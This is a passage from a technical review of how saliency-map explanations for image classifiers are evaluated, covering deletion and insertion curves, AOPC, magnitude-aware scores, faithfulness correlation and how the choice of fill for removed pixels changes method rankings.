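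The choice of weight can change which method scores higher. In the published results on synthetic images of digits, Grad-CAM had a base score of 0.509 and a mask area of 0.418, while a variant called KPCA-CAM had 0.316 and 0.187. With the weight of 1 used there, KPCA-CAM scores 0.128 and Grad-CAM scores 0.091. With any weight below about 0.84, Grad-CAM scores higher.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, LAX had the best MSI. LAX comes from the same paper and learns its masks by optimising an approximation of the metric. Its base score of 0.345 was only fifth out of six, below Grad-CAM's 0.374, but its masks covered 34 percent of the image, while Grad-CAM's covered 60 percent. LAX came first because MSI penalises mask size, and any weight above about 0.11 on that penalty gives the same winner.

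A weight of 1 may even be too low to stop Fake-CAM from scoring well. The published scores imply that the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on about 94 percent of unmasked images, and it would be right on about 10 percent of blank ones. Fake-CAM's base score would then be the difference, about 0.84, and subtracting an area of 1 would give an MSI of −0.16. That is worse than LAX's 0.007 but better than all five established methods in the comparison, which scored between −0.21 and −0.37.

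The threshold is no better justified. Singh and colleagues use 0.5 for two datasets and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, and recommend searching for the value that gives the highest MSI. This tunes the test to produce good scores. It also wrongly assumes that 0.5 means the same thing in every method's maps. An evaluator who uses MSI should choose the threshold on separate images, and report the base score and the mask area as well as the total.

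### When one image is enough

If the explanation is already a mask, the evaluator doesn't need to choose a threshold, and one keep-only image and one removal image test exactly the region it marks. This applies to methods that search directly for a region, if their masks have sharp edges. The evaluator should report both results with the area of the mask. If one mask is smaller than another and does better on both tests, it is the better mask on this evidence. If it is smaller but does worse, the ranking depends on how much accuracy or probability we are willing to give up for a smaller mask, and no formula can settle that for every use.

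In some text models, one component selects a passage and a second predicts from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, because we know what the second component received.

For a saliency map, the evaluator first has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many words as human annotators marked on average, which is practical but unrelated to how many words the model used. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) keeps a chosen percentage of the highest-scoring parts of the input. Zheng and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the right percentage without a known answer, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

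Even the kind of cut-off can change which method scores better. Singh and colleagues calculated Fid− for their synthetic digits in two ways, each over a range of cut-offs. When they kept all pixels above a given value, Grad-CAM did better than KPCA-CAM (0.255 against 0.388). When they kept a given percentage of pixels, KPCA-CAM was slightly ahead (0.175 against 0.183). Grad-CAM's maps have high values over a larger area, so a cut-off by value keeps more of the image.

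A percentage cut-off gives every method the same number of pixels, but a single percentage can still favour one method over another. One may find the most important spot first, while another may do better once the mask is large enough to cover the whole object. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) therefore averages over many mask sizes instead of picking an arbitrary one.

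## Scoring a sequence of masked images: deletion and insertion

An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by masking the image step by step until nothing is left and recording the model's output at each step. The usual score is the area under the curve of these outputs. The curve covers every mask size, so a map can't improve its score by highlighting more of the image. Fake-CAM would gain nothing, because it gives all pixels but one the same value, which leaves almost no order for removing them. Software may remove tied pixels row by row, so breaking ties at random is safer.

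### The deletion and insertion algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues published the standard versions of both algorithms along with RISE. Deletion starts from the full photograph:

1. Record the model's probability for the chosen class.
2. Rank all pixels by saliency, highest first.
3. Turn the next N pixels in the ranking black and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is black.
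5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

Both axes run from 0 to 1, so the area does too. A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early.

Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph. The evaluator restores the original pixels N at a time, again in order of decreasing saliency, until the photograph is complete. A high insertion score is good. Deletion extends the removal test to all mask sizes, and insertion does the same for the keep-only test. The two algorithms use different fills because classifiers react differently to black and to blur.

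Suppose a saliency map ranks the four equal regions of an image in the order A, B, C, D. The table shows the class probability as the evaluator removes the regions one at a time, in the map's order and in reverse.

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

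Each step covers a quarter of the image, so its area is a quarter of the average of the probabilities before and after it. For the map's order, the total is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. Removing the regions in reverse order gives about 0.59, so the map's order reflects what the prediction depends on much better.

The reverse order also gives the insertion curve for this fill. Once D, C and B are gone, only A remains, and the probability is 0.30. Read from right to left, the row gives the probabilities as the evaluator restores A, B, C and D: 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90. Insertion is therefore the same measurement as removing the least relevant regions first, provided both use the same fill. If one uses black and the other uses blur, the results can differ.

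### From pixel flipping to the area over the curve

These algorithms grew out of an earlier test called pixel flipping. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used it on handwritten digits. Flipping turns a black pixel white or a white one black, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a fill. The paper's explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. Pixels can receive negative scores, which mark evidence against the class.

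Flipping can also test negative scores. Bach and colleagues computed maps that explained images of a 3 as if they were an 8, then flipped the pixels that the maps marked as evidence against an 8. Partway through the flipping, the classifier identified the 3s as 8s. Turning 4s into 9s worked less well. The flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

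A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by replacing small regions with other values. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Tomsett and colleagues write as:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 1 to L

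Here L is the number of removal steps, f(x₀) is the model's output for the original image and f(xₖ) is its output after k steps. The evaluator averages the result over all images. In the four-region example, removing regions in the map's order gives drops of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, so the AOPC is 2.80/5, or 0.56. Removing them in reverse order gives an AOPC of 1.65/5, or 0.33.

Papers call these orders most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). A good map has a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF. Samek and colleagues also use the area between the two curves, which rewards a map for getting both ends of the ranking right. In the example it is 0.56 − 0.33 = 0.23.

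AOPC measures the fall from the starting output, whereas the deletion score uses the output itself. Suppose a classifier gives a different image a probability of 0.30, which stays the same however much the evaluator removes. The AOPC is 0, but the deletion score is 0.30, as good as in the example above, although the map highlighted nothing that affected the output.

A low deletion score can come from an unconfident model. This hardly matters when comparing several maps for one model on the same images, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four explanation methods on two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. All four had lower (better) deletion scores and lower (worse) insertion scores on VGG16. We would expect this pattern if VGG16 gave lower probabilities to masked images.

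Samek and colleagues used region removal to compare LRP with gradient maps and with deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activity back onto the image. LRP did best on three large collections of photographs. Several of the researchers had developed LRP, but LRP doesn't use masked images, so it had no built-in advantage in the test.

### RISE and the problem of circularity

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on the ImageNet validation photographs, scoring the class the network ranked highest. With ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. These 2018 results helped make the two scores popular, but they are of little use in choosing a method today.

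RISE had an advantage because its maps and the deletion score both come from darkening parts of the photograph and recording the class probability. For ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues made each RISE map by running the network on 8,000 copies of the photograph with random parts darkened. A Grad-CAM map, by contrast, comes from gradients on the unmasked image. If the network reacts oddly to dark patches, this can influence both the RISE map and its score.

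The advantage doesn't guarantee a good score. Petsiuk and colleagues also tested a sliding window, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the change in probability. Although this method also uses masking, it had the worst deletion and insertion scores of the four methods on both networks.

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, acknowledge the problem for their own masking method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe). HiPe replaces large overlapping blocks of the image with their average colour, then repeats this with smaller blocks wherever the output changed most. On 1,000 MSCOCO images, HiPe had the best insertion score of nine methods, 0.68, just ahead of Grad-CAM's 0.67. Cooper and colleagues say they would expect this, because HiPe and the score perturb the input in comparable ways. But HiPe's deletion score of 0.43 was worse than Grad-CAM's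 0.41, and RISE's insertion score of 0.65 was also worse than Grad-CAM's. Cooper and colleagues attribute RISE's lower score to the randomness of its masks.

Method and metric overlap more in *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which trains a network on two objectives to produce saliency maps. One rewards maps whose values correlate with the change in the model's output when patches are removed. The other rewards similarity to existing methods' maps, which Guo and colleagues first filter using ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion, insertion and a version of AOPC. They report that DeepFaith has the best overall results on these same ten metrics.

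Optimising a map for faithfulness is reasonable, and success on new images shows that the training worked. That success is weak evidence that the maps would also outperform the others if pixels were removed differently. A fairer comparison would use a fill and a removal unit that none of the competing methods used to make its maps.

### What a ranking leaves out

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only a map's ranking of the pixels. Suppose the map in the four-region example gives A, B, C and D saliencies of 6, 3, 1 and 0. Adding 10 to each gives 16, 13, 11 and 10. The original map puts 60 percent of its saliency on A and none on D, while the altered one spreads it fairly evenly. Both maps rank the regions in the same order, so they produce the same curves and get the same scores.

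Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, propose Magnitude Aligned Scoring, or MAS, to tell such maps apart. At each step they compare the model's output with the share of total saliency in the pixels now visible, ignoring plus and minus signs:

penalty at step k = |output at step k − share of saliency visible at step k|

MAS insertion = area under the output curve − area under the penalty curve

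MAS deletion = area under the output curve + area under the penalty curve

MAS first rescales the model's output to run from 0 to 1 and adjusts the curve so that it moves in only one direction. In the four-region example, the rescaled outputs during deletion are 1, 0.375, 0.125, 0 and 0. Under the original map, the shares of saliency still visible are 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which are very close to the outputs, and MAS deletion is 0.26. Under the altered map, the shares are 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.20 and 0, and MAS deletion worsens to 0.45.

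Walker and colleagues illustrate the effect with two maps for a photograph of a warplane. One is a noisy map from left integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along part of a path from a blank image to the photograph. The other is a cleaner map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Ordinary insertion scores the noisy map higher, at 0.992 against 0.975. MAS subtracts penalties of 0.183 from the noisy map and 0.067 from the cleaner one, so the cleaner map scores higher, at 0.908 against 0.809.

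Walker and colleagues treat this reversal as a correction. But a cleaner map isn't necessarily more faithful, and guided backpropagation is a questionable example of a good method. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work showing that its maps can stay the same when the later layers of the network change, and that it partly reconstructs the image. MAS detects a real difference between maps, but whether it gives the better score to the right one depends on its central assumption that saliency should be proportional to the change in output.

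Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, doesn't need a curve. The evaluator removes many different sets of pixels, each time from the full image, and checks whether the sets with more saliency cause larger drops:

Faithfulness Correlation = correlation between bₖ and Δₖ

bₖ = total saliency of the pixels in set k

Δₖ = f(full image) − f(image without set k)

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. In the table for the four-region example, removing A lowers the probability by 0.50, A and B by 0.70, D by 0.05, and C and D by 0.20. The original map's saliency totals for these sets are 6, 9, 0 and 1, which gives a correlation of 0.99. The altered map's totals are 16, 29, 10 and 21, and the correlation falls to 0.77. It falls only because the sets differ in size. If every set had the same number of pixels, adding a constant to the map would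 raise all the totals equally and leave the correlation unchanged.

Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues in 2019, is stricter because it treats the saliency map as a numerical forecast. The evaluator changes the image at random many times and calculates:

infidelity = average of (Σ saliencyᵢ × changeᵢ − [f(image) − f(image − change)])²

The sum runs over all pixels i, and changeᵢ is the amount subtracted from each. Suppose an evaluator darkens 100 pixels by 20 units each, and each has a saliency of 0.0001. The map then predicts a drop of 100 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.20. If the output falls by 0.15, the squared error is 0.0025, and a lower error is better.

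This formula needs saliency measured in output per unit of brightness. Gradients have these units, but many other maps don't, so evaluators often rescale each map before scoring it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) chooses the scale that suits each map best. Its method replaces the gradient with a "pullback", a backward calculation that softens the network's on/off switches without changing the network's predictions.

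Infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation can disagree. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested pullbacks on ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For plain gradient maps, pullbacks improved infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 and the correlation from 0.24 to 0.39. For FusionGrad, which averages maps over slightly altered images and networks, they improved infidelity from 58.5 to 10.1 but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.31.

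Guo and colleagues present a proof that a map with the best possible correlation also has the best possible ranking, and therefore scores best on deletion, insertion and AOPC. The proof assumes that one map can be best for every choice of removed patches. This can fail for the photograph with two cows. Suppose that removing either cow changes nothing, removing the grass lowers the probability slightly, and removing both cows lowers it a lot. The grass must then be more salient than either cow. But removing both cows lowers the probability more than removing one cow and the grass, so the other cow must be more salient than the grass. No set of saliency values satisfies both conditions.

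### Settings that change the score

The names of these scores leave many details unspecified. The next table uses only the probabilities from the four-region example, with the regions removed in the map's order. The image, map and model are the same throughout.

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion, one region at a time | 0.30 |
| Deletion, two regions at a time | 0.35 |
| Deletion, with probabilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
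| Deletion, average height over the first half of the curve | 0.48 |
| AOPC, dividing by L + 1 | 0.56 |
| AOPC, dividing by L | 0.70 |

Step size matters less when the steps are small. Cooper and colleagues remove 1 percent of the pixels at a time. Walker and colleagues remove as many pixels as there are in one row of the image, which is about 0.4 percent of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

Removing single pixels and removing patches are different tests, even when each step removes the same area. Tomsett and colleagues prefer single pixels because patches require an assumption about the size of the features that matter. Satkiewicz and colleagues use patches for Faithfulness Correlation because neighbouring pixels form edges, textures and parts of objects. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently when they compute RISE maps, since tiny changes can cause large swings in a classifier's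 output, but for their deletion score they still remove pixels that are ranked individually. A comparison should at least use the same removal unit for every method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* (2024) tests explanations on 70 chest X-rays by blacking out single pixels for Grad-CAM but whole segments for LIME, so a difference between the curves could come from the removal unit.

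The choice of output also has a large effect. Some evaluators use the raw class score, or logit, instead of the probability. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the gap between the logits by 2.4, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 reduces it by only 0.4. Using logits gives much more weight to changes near certainty. If an evaluator scores the true class of a misclassified image, and that class starts with a probability of 0.02, almost any map will get an excellent deletion score.

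Walker and colleagues describe two insertion scores from Kapishnikov and colleagues in 2019. The softmax information curve (SIC) uses the class probability, while the accuracy information curve (AIC) replaces it with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Both restore pixels in groups of increasing size and adjust the curve so that it never falls. If restoring more of the photograph reduces the probability from 0.70 to 0.40, the adjusted curve stays at 0.70, which hides evidence that the new pixels counted against the class.

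Evaluators also differ in how much of the curve they count. Guo and colleagues include two scores that stop once the prediction has changed significantly, for example when another class becomes the top prediction. This avoids counting nearly blank images, but the stopping point then varies from map to map.

Most of these measures are still in use. Guo and colleagues use deletion, insertion, a version of AOPC, Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity. Satkiewicz and colleagues also use Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity, with logits. The shared name "infidelity" can mislead, because Guo and colleagues redefine it as a correlation, where higher is better, while Satkiewicz and colleagues report a squared error, where lower is better.

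*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIG, a method that builds up the image from broad structure to fine detail and adds up the gradients along the way. The paper reports insertion, deletion and the difference between them (DiffID). It also reports scores for removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and the least relevant first (LeRF), with the removed pixels replaced by estimated values.

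Their results for ResNet18 on photographs of pets show why a paper should report the separate scores as well as their difference. SIG had the best insertion score, 0.624. SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates saliency on few features, had the best deletion score, 0.066. But BIG, which adds up gradients as a blurred image becomes sharp, had the best DiffID, 0.546, because it came second on both insertion and deletion.

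## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A deletion score mixes two effects: the loss of evidence and the distribution shift that the fill causes.

In the four-region example, suppose that a black patch anywhere lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10. The probabilities are then 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 for every order of removal, and the area is 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. This is better than the 0.30 that the map's order scored before, but the reverse order also scores 0.20, so the test no longer distinguishes the two orders.

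### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a similar problem in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in a photograph of a flatworm. The network misclassified the image whether they removed the most salient patches, the least salient or a random selection. Its answers were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", which fit a pattern of black squares better than a worm. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, because the fill that is supposed to represent missing pixels itself influences the prediction.

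Blacking out a random half of each photograph in a set of 10,000 concentrated the model's predictions in a few classes, including "maze" and "carton". Many predictions changed early even when the least salient patches were removed first.

They then removed the top-ranked patches of four explanations: the ResNet's own LIME explanation, one made for a ResNet trained from a different random start, one made for a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test gave no reason to prefer LIME to a random choice for this network. The bias could have distorted the explanations as well as the test, because LIME itself relies on masked images. LIME explanations made with eight different fill colours agreed with one another barely more than random explanations did.

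### Plain colours and noise

A plain colour removes all the detail in a region, but it also creates edges. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) point out in *EvalAttAI* that models never learned to process such sharp contrasts, and that the choice of colour can change accuracy drastically. The edges can also give a classifier false evidence, as when it takes an oval piece of a photograph for a balloon because the fill draws an outline that was not in the original. Petsiuk and colleagues start their insertion test from a blurred canvas partly to avoid such edges.

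Changing the colour doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias whether they filled the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images containing only the fill, and for most fills the networks confidently predicted some class. A network may not treat grey as an absence of evidence, even if it looks empty to us.

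The name of a fill can also be misleading. Many programs subtract the mean colour from a photograph before passing it to the network. Setting pixels to zero makes them black if done before the subtraction, but gives them the mean colour if done after.

Some evaluators fill each segment with its own mean colour, which looks less intrusive but risks leaving information in the image. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) showed that this hid less from the model than a single fixed colour did, and that the difference grew as the segments became smaller. Small segments are already nearly uniform, so replacing them with their means produces a slightly coarser copy of the photograph.

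No colour is neutral even for a linear classifier. Replacing a pixel changes the output as follows:

drop = weight × (brightness − fill brightness)

Suppose pixel A has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9, and pixel B has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.6. With a black fill of 0, removing A lowers the output by 0.9 and removing B lowers it by 1.2, so the correct ranking for that fill puts B first. With a grey fill of 0.5, the drops are 0.4 and 0.2, so the correct ranking changes to put A first.

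Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. With a zero fill, the best ranking depends on weight times brightness, which favours RISE and integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along the path from a blank image). If the evaluator adds random noise to the pixels instead, brightness no longer matters and the best ranking should depend only on the weights, which plain gradients show. The second proof has a sign error. Their noise is always positive, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, and reversing the gradient ranking gives the lowest deletion score. Even with this corrected, the best ranking still depends on the fill.

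In a comparison of more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable, but only because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. The score may therefore mostly reward maps that quickly make the image look normal again.

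Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the saliency map to the photograph, instead of replacing pixels, and measure how much the accuracy falls. This keeps the image close to the original, but it tests sensitivity to tiny changes, which is what a gradient measures by definition. Plain gradients did best, as the researchers had expected, but this is poor evidence that gradients would also identify the regions whose removal matters.

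### Blur, interpolation and inpainting

Blurring a region avoids sharp edges but leaves some of the evidence in place. Petsiuk and colleagues decided against it for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs and could still roughly recognise the classes by eye. Blur reduced the missingness bias in their ResNet but didn't remove it. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, prefer blur but acknowledge that the altered images are still outliers. A stronger blur removes more evidence but makes the region more like a patch of plain colour.

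Another option is interpolation, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, uses a simple version to avoid visible artefacts. A variant called noisy linear imputation adds a little noise to the estimates. Interpolation works well for a gap in a clear sky, but less well for a large gap in a complicated scene, where it leaves a smear.

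Generative inpainting uses an image generator to fill the removed region with plausible content. *IBO* (2024) does this with a diffusion model for microscope images of tissue, because ordinary masking of these images often produces inputs unlike the training data. A good generator can make the altered image look natural, but it can also recreate the evidence that was removed.

Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. A faithful map highlights the snow, so the evaluator removes it. The generator then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful map gets a bad deletion score. Inpainting is safest when the evidence is an object and not its surroundings, but an evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which one the model uses.

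Restoring the evidence is sometimes reasonable. With a perfect generator, averaging the model's predictions over many possible fillings would show what it predicts when only the visible pixels are known. A region then matters only if it adds something that its surroundings don't already imply. This is worth measuring, but whether the model used the region is a separate question, and the two answers can differ widely, as in the snow example.

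Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that filling the removed region with a patch from a random training photograph made the original prediction collapse quickly. Such patches contain natural pixels unrelated to the image under test, but they may show parts of other objects, which gives the network contradictory evidence.

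Picard and colleagues found that fills that removed more information generally produced images less like the training data. They measured information removal by how far the class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They proposed searching for a fill image that produces almost no activity in the layer before the final one. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fills, but the search may not find the best image, and each network needs its own.

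### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the evaluator has to replace the removed pixels with others. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers can work with any number of tokens, so the evaluator can delete the tokens for the removed patches, or use attention masking, which keeps the attention layers from using them. If the removed region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole patch, so the network loses slightly more of the image than the evaluator intended.

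With tokens deleted, the transformer usually kept its prediction or gave a reasonable one for what was left of the image. The LIME test that had failed on the ResNet worked on the transformer. The transformer's own explanation did best, followed by one from a transformer of the same design, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect. Blacking out pixels did less harm to the transformer than to the ResNet, but deleting tokens worked better.

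Poolpol and colleagues applied attention masking to breast MRI scans in September 2026. Their dataset had 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 792 for training and 114 for validation, and tested the maps on the remaining 116. The classifier processes each slice of a scan with one transformer and combines the slices with another.

They compared seven explanation methods. Five of them explain a particular class: Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant called HiResCAM, and three methods that combine attention weights with gradients. The table gives the deletion scores of these five with four ways of removing patches. Lower scores are better.

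| Map | Black | Minimum of the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, the best map beat the random one by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. Switching from black fill to masking hardly changed the best score but raised the random one from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches evidently destroyed the prediction wherever they were. All the black-fill scores are close to 0.33. A classifier that gave every scan the same three probabilities would also average 0.33 on this measure, because the researchers weight the three classes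 equally.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fills of a fixed intensity make the methods look similar to random masking. Their results support this for black but not for the other two fills. The best map and the random one differed by 0.077 with white and by 0.153 with the scan's own minimum, nearly as much as with attention masking. Their "black" and "white" were ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. The scan's minimum is a value that occurs in the classifier's usual input, which may be why it worked better.

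The top-scoring method changed with the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout scored best with black, Grad-CAM scored best with white and with the minimum, and they tied for first with attention masking. But the two methods never differed by more than 0.010, well within the uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that either is better. It also tested only one classifier, whose accuracy was 0.57. GMAR's deletion score with attention masking is 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, but this doesn't change which methods scored best.

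### Class-specific and class-agnostic maps

In a direct comparison, Grad-CAM has an advantage over last-layer attention and attention rollout because it is the only one of the three that is given the class being scored.

For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues removed the class information from the gradient methods by averaging their maps over all three classes. They also used each gradient's absolute value, so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409, while last-layer attention scored 0.407. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM fell from 0.637 to 0.528, below last-layer attention's 0.562.

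Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from the class information rather than from a better way of finding important regions. The averaging may also have damaged the maps in other ways, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that averaging is the best method. Someone who wants to know why a scan was called malignant still has good reason to prefer the class-specific map. The averaged map is useful for testing the claim that gradients find important regions better than attention weights do.

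### Do trained networks cope with masked images?

Some researchers think these worries are exaggerated. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that networks are never trained on masked images but write that, in practice, trained networks "continue to work fine on masked inputs". They use a grey fill in their evaluation.

Some networks tolerate covered pixels better than others. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50s that had been trained differently, covering random regions of the images with the mean colour. The predictions of the first, which was trained in the standard way, deteriorated quickly. The second had been trained on heavily altered photographs, and it confidently gave the right class even when much of the image was covered. It had apparently learned to ignore uniform patches. The transformers that Jain and colleagues tested were also fairly robust.

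But the claim is too broad, because the standard ResNet50s in both studies did badly. Gupta and colleagues also found that the fill can matter on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Their method searches for masks that keep the class probability high, so a network will appear to handle those masks well. A deletion test also uses many masks that were not chosen for that purpose. The evaluator therefore has to measure whether a network handles a given fill well.

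### Testing the fill before the maps

Blücher and colleagues propose a simple measurement that doesn't need a saliency map. The evaluator removes regions in random order, records the probability of the originally predicted class, and calculates the area under the curve. A low area means the prediction collapses no matter which regions are removed, as it did with black patches in the MRI study. The fill affected this area more than the number of regions, their shape or the choice of network did. Diffusion inpainting gave the highest areas, and deleting a transformer's tokens gave similar ones. Plain colours worked better with a few large regions, while interpolation and diffusion worked better with many small ones.

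A fill that removes nothing would give the highest area, so the evaluator should also check that the fill destroys evidence. For a plain colour, the evaluator can give the network an image made only of that colour and check that it doesn't confidently predict a class. For inpainting, a better check uses an image whose evidence is known, such as one with a watermark that the network had to use. If the generator paints the watermark back, the test needs a different fill.

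When single pixels are removed at random, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the drop in the model's score to isolated pixels, which make the image look unnatural. The problem arises with both zero and noise fills. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also warns that scattered removal can confuse a model more than orderly removal. A random map can therefore beat a smooth one just because it scatters the removed pixels more. A fairer control would be a map with similar shapes in the wrong places, such as the map for a different photograph.

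Blücher and colleagues also showed that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on these choices. They ranked several methods on 100 photographs, using 40 combinations of fill, region size and network. Removing the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. When the random-removal area was low, the random map ranked above established methods.

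Blücher and colleagues recommend subtracting the area under the curve for one removal order from the area for the other, which reduced the number of rankings to 7. A fill that lowers every prediction pulls both curves down, so subtraction cancels much of its effect. In the example where any black patch causes a collapse, the difference is 0 for every map, which at least shows that the test has failed. But Picard and colleagues tried the same subtraction with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the rankings still changed with the fill. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues tested too few fills that remove a lot of information. Subtraction is worth doing, but the choice of fill still matters.

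### Choosing a fill and repeating the test

For a vision transformer, leaving patches out is the natural first choice. For a convolutional network, the mean colour is reasonable if the network still performs well when randomly chosen pixels are replaced with it. If it doesn't, interpolation with small regions is an alternative that takes little compute. For medical scans, a plain fill should at least have an intensity that occurs in real scans.

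The fill should also differ from any that the explanation methods use internally. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's mean colour because some of the methods it tests start from a black image. Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage of a matching fill for Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of hidden regions. Shapley values scored best when the fills matched, but they still beat the other methods otherwise.

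Filling the removed pixels with the same baseline that the explanation method uses doesn't always improve its score. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) tested integrated gradients with a mean-colour fill. The method scored 0.42 when its path also started from the mean colour and 2.54 when it started from noise (higher is better).

A second fill is most informative if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Black and mean grey both create hard edges, so agreement between them adds little. A plain colour and a blur are a better pair, because the colour tends to disrupt the image and the blur tends to leave evidence behind. The evaluator should use the same saliency maps, images and removal units for both fills, and report the random map's score for each.

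In a November 2026 study, Kakati and Puhan introduced MambaLIFT, an explanation method for VMamba, a network that processes an image as sequences of patches. They compared it mainly with MambaLRP, an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation. They chose the settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the final comparison on another 1,000. Their score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, calculated from raw class scores.

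Before the final comparison, the researchers chose the mean colour as the main fill and set the criteria for judging the results. A win required a statistically significant difference and a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero. Two methods would count as equivalent if the whole 90 percent interval for their difference lay between −0.10 and 0.10. MambaLIFT would count as "non-inferior" (not meaningfully worse) if the whole 95 percent interval lay above −0.10.

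With the mean colour, MambaLIFT scored higher on both versions of VMamba, by 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger. With a blur, it was non-inferior on the smaller and equivalent on the larger, where the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.09. Kakati and Puhan had tuned both methods with the mean-colour fill, which may be one reason the lead shrank. They therefore claim an advantage only for the mean colour and say that it depends on the fill.

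## Retraining the model on masked images, and how a mask's shape reveals the label

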